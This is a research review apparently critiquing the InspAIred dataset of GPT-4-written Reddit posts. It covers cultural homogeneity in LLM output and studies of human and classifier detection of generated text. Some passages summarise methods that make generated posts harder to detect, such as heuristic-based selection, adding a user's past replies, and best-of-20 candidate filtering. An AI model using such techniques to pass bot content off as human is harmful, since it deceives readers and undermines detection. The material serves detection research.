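In *One world, one opinion?*, published in the same proceedings as InspAIred, Goethals and Rhue (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 questions such as who is the greatest poet or the most influential economist. They used ten languages, 15 professions and five adjectives, and ran each combination five times on each model, for 11,250 prompts. In every profession, one person appeared in more than two thirds of the answers. Alan Turing appeared in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists.

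Answers about politics and art varied more. Gandhi was the most frequent political figure in most languages, but Mao Zedong came first in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali. The study has no human answers for comparison, and many people would name Turing too. Its results make it plausible that GPT-4 repeatedly named a few heroes in InspAIred, but Ignat and colleagues don't report how often each name occurs, though anyone could count them in the published dataset.

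Stories can also differ in their details but share a plot. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Norwegian stories had fjords and Palestinian ones had olive trees, but in most stories someone in a small town or village solved a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a community event. Some Indian protagonists wanted to leave their village for an education, although many of them later returned. The contrast between local details and a shared plot resembles the one between GPT-4's national references and its generic praise of Kalam. But the study used one very short prompt, and a more detailed one might produce more varied plots.

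Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. With suggestions, Indian essays moved closer to unaided American writing than American essays did to unaided Indian writing. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions often described worship, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

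The effect on similarity was small to medium (0.44). The significance test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them, so the result is less certain than the test implies. Without suggestions, 13 of 24 Indians chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance. An important difference from InspAIred is that the researchers didn't tell GPT-4o where the writer lived, so its suggestions defaulted to pizza, sushi and Christmas. When Ignat and colleagues told GPT-4 to write as an Indian, it wrote about Kalam and ISRO.

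### Tests of newer models

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Be My Cheese?* tested how well models carry cultural nuance into 15 languages. GPT-5 averaged 2.10 out of 3, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.97, and the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B averaged 1.09. More capable models evidently do better, though even GPT-5 had plenty of room to improve. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found a significant bias towards individualism in GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. The bias was smaller in Gemini than in the other two, with an effect size of about 0.3 for each comparison.

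Navneet (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, had five models rewrite 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. The models removed about 10% of the expressions typical of each variety, with rates from 3.5% to 20.5% depending on the model. Asking them to preserve such expressions reduced the losses by 29%.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that models matched a group's typical answers more closely than people did in some subject areas, and less closely in several others. It warns that a high score shows only agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge. A model could score well on this test and still write 1,000 posts that are far more alike than real people's posts are.

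### The outsider's view

In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the world is missing from the data, models and tests used to develop AI. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They write that models often describe cultures "through an outsider's lens". In their invented example, a Romanian boy asks for male role models and an AI system suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu because of his lasting impact on the country. They want AI to work equally well for different groups, learn from diverse data and annotators, and have developers from all over the world.

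The InspAIred results fit the idea that GPT-4 writes as an outsider to both countries better than the idea that it writes from a Western point of view. Across the 20 LIWC categories, GPT-4's averages differ from those of real posts by about 0.8 points for India and 1.0 for the UK. If GPT-4's main problem were that it knew too little about non-Western countries, its Indian posts should differ more from real ones than its UK posts do. GPT-4's posts for both countries lack much of the everyday life that people write about on Reddit, and more Indian training data might not change that.

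Miao and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to a user's culture can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people who belong to more than one culture. For the Indian posts, InspAIred gave GPT-4 only the writer's country and use of Reddit, plus any clues in the sample post, and GPT-4 often made the writer an admirer of the space programme.

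## How well readers and classifiers tell generated posts from human ones

Ignat and colleagues write that people find it hard to tell GPT-4's posts from real ones, but they didn't test this. They base the claim on their own reading of the posts and on an earlier study of weaker models. They did test a classifier, which scored well, although several features of the dataset made its task easier.

### What readers can detect

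In the earlier study, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) showed 4,000 people self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, a freelancing site and a dating site. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two predecessors of GPT-4, had written about half of them. Participants identified the source correctly 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Neither a bonus payment for accuracy nor immediate feedback helped.

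The participants agreed with each other slightly more than chance would explain, so they weren't guessing at random. Some of their shared beliefs were wrong. For example, they were more likely to attribute a text to AI if it had grammatical errors, but separate raters found such errors in 19.6% of the human texts and only 14.8% of the generated ones. Jakesch and colleagues then used these beliefs to select generated texts that would seem human. In three further experiments with 600 people, participants judged the selected texts to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts that people had written.

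These results are weak evidence about InspAIred. GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-3, but Jakesch and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on tens of thousands of real profiles, while GPT-4 was given one sample post per request. A weaker model fine-tuned this way may imitate a website's style better. The useful clues also differ, since long words were more typical of people in the 2022 study, whereas GPT-4's posts are more formal than people's in InspAIred. If scores on the analytic index followed bell curves, labelling every post above the midpoint between the real and generated averages as GPT-4's would be right about 64% of the time. Readers can notice formal prose without calculating the index.

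A closer comparison is *MAiDE-up*, by Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea (2024), which collected 10,000 real hotel reviews in ten languages and had GPT-4 write 10,000 more, using a prompt much like InspAIred's. Ten native speakers classified a sample of 100 real and 100 generated reviews and were right 71.5% of the time. With 200 judgements, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so they clearly beat chance. They tended to attribute complex and formal reviews to AI, which would have been a sensible rule for InspAIred too.

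Results for Reddit itself are a little lower. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people Reddit posts followed by two conversations, one real and one generated. Participants picked the real conversation 61% of the time, and did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Meta's Llama 3 70B (56%). The task was easier than judging a single post, because they could compare the two conversations and knew that exactly one was real.

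Bouleimen and colleagues also studied the comments of the 58 people who were right at least 80% of the time. About half of these comments mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. However, each participant judged only about six pairs. If they all had the same 61% chance of being right, around 50 would have scored that high by luck, so these 58 may not have been much better than the others.

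Experience with LLMs seems to help readers a lot in spotting generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Four people who rarely or never used LLMs for writing labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-generated, but also 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used LLMs for writing caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. Across 300 articles, some written by newer models or edited to avoid detection, the majority vote of these five was wrong only once.

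Individual experts were less reliable. One of the five caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of 30 after the researchers told the model to sound more human. The researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds were similar to that of the first participant, who did exceptionally well, so the results show how well experienced readers can do, not how well a typical ChatGPT user would.

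Russell and colleagues make no claims about social media posts, which are much shorter and so contain fewer clues. But some of the clues their experts used, such as vaguely optimistic endings, also appear in InspAIred. For example, GPT-4's post about the broadcaster David Attenborough ends by calling his passion "truly inspiring in these challenging times".

Readers still have trouble identifying the output of some newer models. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the small model Gemma3:4b had altered. Excluding "don't know" answers, the votes on altered posts were almost evenly split, with 276 for AI and 275 for a human. An AI-altered post is harder to identify than a fully generated one if it keeps much of the original wording.

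These studies suggest that ordinary readers would do somewhat better than chance on InspAIred, with perhaps 60% to 70% accuracy, and that people who often write with LLMs would do better still. This is a guess, because the studies used other kinds of text.

### The classifier test

For the classifier test, Ignat and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, which they had also used to label most of the real posts, to give each post three labels at once: inspiring or not, India or UK, and real or generated. They split the 6,000 posts into training, validation and test sets in two different ways. Each time, they used the validation posts to choose the best version of the model and the test posts to score it.

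| | Larger training set | Smaller training set |
|---|---|---|
| Training posts | 3,840 (64%) | 480 (8%) |
| Validation posts | 960 (16%) | 120 (2%) |
| Test posts | 1,200 (20%) | 5,400 (90%) |
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 75.0% |
| F1 | 96.3% | 91.1% |
| Cube root of accuracy | 96.2% | 90.9% |

The paper reports 600 training posts for the smaller set-up, a figure that includes the validation posts.

F1 is surprisingly far above accuracy, by 16 points in the smaller set-up, probably because a post counts towards accuracy only if all three of its labels are right, while F1 gives credit for each label separately. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't define its accuracy score, but the reported figures fit it. If a classifier gets each label right with probability *p*, and its errors on the three labels are independent, it gets all three right with probability *p*³. The cube root of the accuracy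 is within 0.2 points of F1 in both set-ups, although the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Scikit-learn, a popular Python library, also calculates accuracy this way by default when each item has several labels.

On this reading, the classifier got about 96% of individual labels right with the larger training set and made at least one mistake on about 130 of the 1,200 test posts. With the smaller training set, it got about 91% of labels right and made at least one mistake on 1,350 of the 5,400 test posts.

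Ignat and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50%, on the grounds that the dataset is evenly balanced, but this is correct only for the country label. Two thirds of the posts are inspiring and two thirds are real. A classifier that labelled every post "inspiring" would be right 67% of the time and have an F1 of 80% for that label, since its precision would be two thirds and its recall 100%. An F1 of 91.1% is therefore less impressive than the comparison with 50% suggests. The comparison is also wrong for accuracy if all three labels must be right. The dataset consists of six equally large groups, such as real non-inspiring posts from the UK, so always naming the same group would be right only 17% of the time, and an accuracy of 75.0% would be better than the comparison suggests.

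A classifier that scores 96% would also flag posts less reliably on a real forum, where generated posts might be rarer. Suppose that 5% of posts are generated and that the classifier correctly identifies 96% of each kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 480 generated ones and wrongly flag 380 human ones, so 44% of the posts it flagged would be human.

### A simpler classifier and the role of vocabulary

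The versions of the paper include different classifiers. A June 2024 revision of the preprint adds two to the original April version: Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, and a Random Forest that uses word frequencies and reaches accuracies of 88% to 99%. The final paper, in the proceedings of *The 3rd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP*, omits both and keeps the April experiment with its original scores. Ignat and colleagues include code for both classifiers in their public repository.

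A Random Forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the word "resilience" has more than a certain weight in a post. Its only input is the frequency of single words, so it can't use word order or the structure of an argument or story. Its high accuracy therefore implies that vocabulary alone is enough to classify most of the posts.

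Results for the hotel reviews in MAiDE-up are similar. A Random Forest that used only TF-IDF word weights distinguished real from generated reviews with 87.7% accuracy. It reached 61.0% with only the share of adjectives, 57.3% with only readability, and 53.9% with only the analytic index, barely above the 50% chance level. Missing scores for several languages partly explain this weakness.

Vocabulary reflects subject as well as style, so a classifier could do well on InspAIred by learning which subjects are common in GPT-4's posts, such as the Indian space programme and NHS heroes. It would then be detecting GPT-4's answers to one question about inspiration, and it might fail on GPT-4 posts about other subjects, such as a complaint about rent.

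### What made the task easier

The "inspiring" label is the hardest to interpret. For nine in ten real posts, it is a weak label from an earlier XLM-RoBERTa classifier, so the new classifier largely learned to reproduce the decisions of a very similar model, including its mistakes. The earlier classifier often disagreed with the annotators, so the new one could score 96% on those labels and still agree with people much less often.

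GPT-4's posts all count as inspiring, so once the classifier recognises a post as generated, it can get this label right without judging the content. It can also classify any non-inspiring post as real, including the easily recognised ones about Reddit's rules. Telling real from generated posts among the inspiring ones alone is a fairer test. Ignat and colleagues report that the classifier did this accurately too, but give no separate figure.

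The country label is easy to predict for a different reason, which is that a mention of Chennai, London or the NHS usually identifies the country. A high score for this label therefore doesn't show that the classifier learned anything about how inspiration differs between cultures. Masking the names of places, people and organisations before training would show how much the classifier depends on them.

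The researchers reused each sample post for at least ten generated posts on average, which may have caused another problem. If they split the dataset at random, nearly every generated post in the larger set-up's test data, and about half of those in the smaller set-up's, would have been based on the same sample as a generated post in the training data. The classifier may therefore have recognised GPT-4's imitations of particular posts. Keeping all posts based on one sample on the same side of the split would prevent this.

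The researchers removed toxic and profane posts from the real data, which made it harder to tell generated posts from human ones because rude language is a useful sign of a human author. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found that toxicity was among the features that best separated human replies from generated ones on social media.

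### Other data, models and prompts

The generated posts in InspAIred all come from GPT-4, using one prompt format in five wordings. XLM-RoBERTa learned to separate those posts from real ones, and it could miss posts from a model that tends to use other words and subjects. For example, a model with more recent training data would probably write less about the pandemic, so the classifier would have one less signal for telling its posts from real ones.

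MAiDE-up has the same limitation, since GPT-4 wrote all of its generated reviews. XLM-RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate on MAiDE-up after training on up to 16,000 reviews and 76.6% after training on 200 reviews spread over ten languages. The prompt described reviews as "always in consistent styles, tone, sentence structure", which may have made detection easier.

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader test, with 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Seven LLMs produced the generated texts by paraphrasing human posts three times over. The human and generated texts therefore cover roughly the same subjects, so a detector can't rely on subject as it could in InspAIred.

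Macko and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random generated text a higher score than a random human one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A large version of XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on the dataset scored 0.955, and the best detector, based on Llama 3 8B, scored 0.977. No detector without this training scored above 0.76. Results also depended on the platform. Statistical detectors, which need no training on labelled examples, averaged 0.88 on Discord but only 0.69 on Gab.

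Training on a dataset as broad as MultiSocial doesn't guarantee that a detector works elsewhere. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested an XLM-RoBERTa detector trained on MultiSocial, which was nearly perfect on that dataset's own texts but did substantially worse on posts collected from real social media accounts. InspAIred's classifier was trained on far fewer posts and the output of only one generator, so its scores would probably fall at least as much.

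The prompt also affects how easily a classifier detects generated text. Pagan and colleagues had nine LLMs imitate the replies of users on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier based on BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, to detect them. With a prompt that described the user's interests and style, the classifier's accuracy was at least 85%. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. When they also generated 20 candidates for each reply and kept the one most likely to pass as human, accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%.

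Describing the user had almost no effect by itself. This suggests that telling GPT-4 to be a Reddit user from India or the UK did little to make its style more human. Giving it several posts by one real user instead of a single sample might have worked better.

Posts that are harder to detect aren't necessarily closer to what people would write. In Pagan and colleagues' Reddit data, the prompts that made generated replies hardest for the classifier to detect also lowered their typical similarity in meaning to real replies from 0.25 to 0.20, where 1 means identical. A better prompt for InspAIred could likewise remove GPT-4's formal style without improving its choice of subjects.

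More capable models aren't always harder to detect. Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no harder to detect than an 8-billion-parameter one, and that models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect than models that weren't. In the LinkedIn study, readers recognised 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 37.2% of those altered by the much smaller Gemma3:4b. Neither model's least detectable posts came from telling it not to sound like AI.

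Newer models can also detect generated text. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an article was AI-generated, it identified all 30 of its own articles but only 2 of the 30 by o1-pro that were meant to sound human. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which tested models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, concludes that current models can identify a human or AI author from a single text. The InspAIred posts are public, so researchers could give the same sample to such a model and to human readers to test the claim that people can't tell the generated posts from the human ones.
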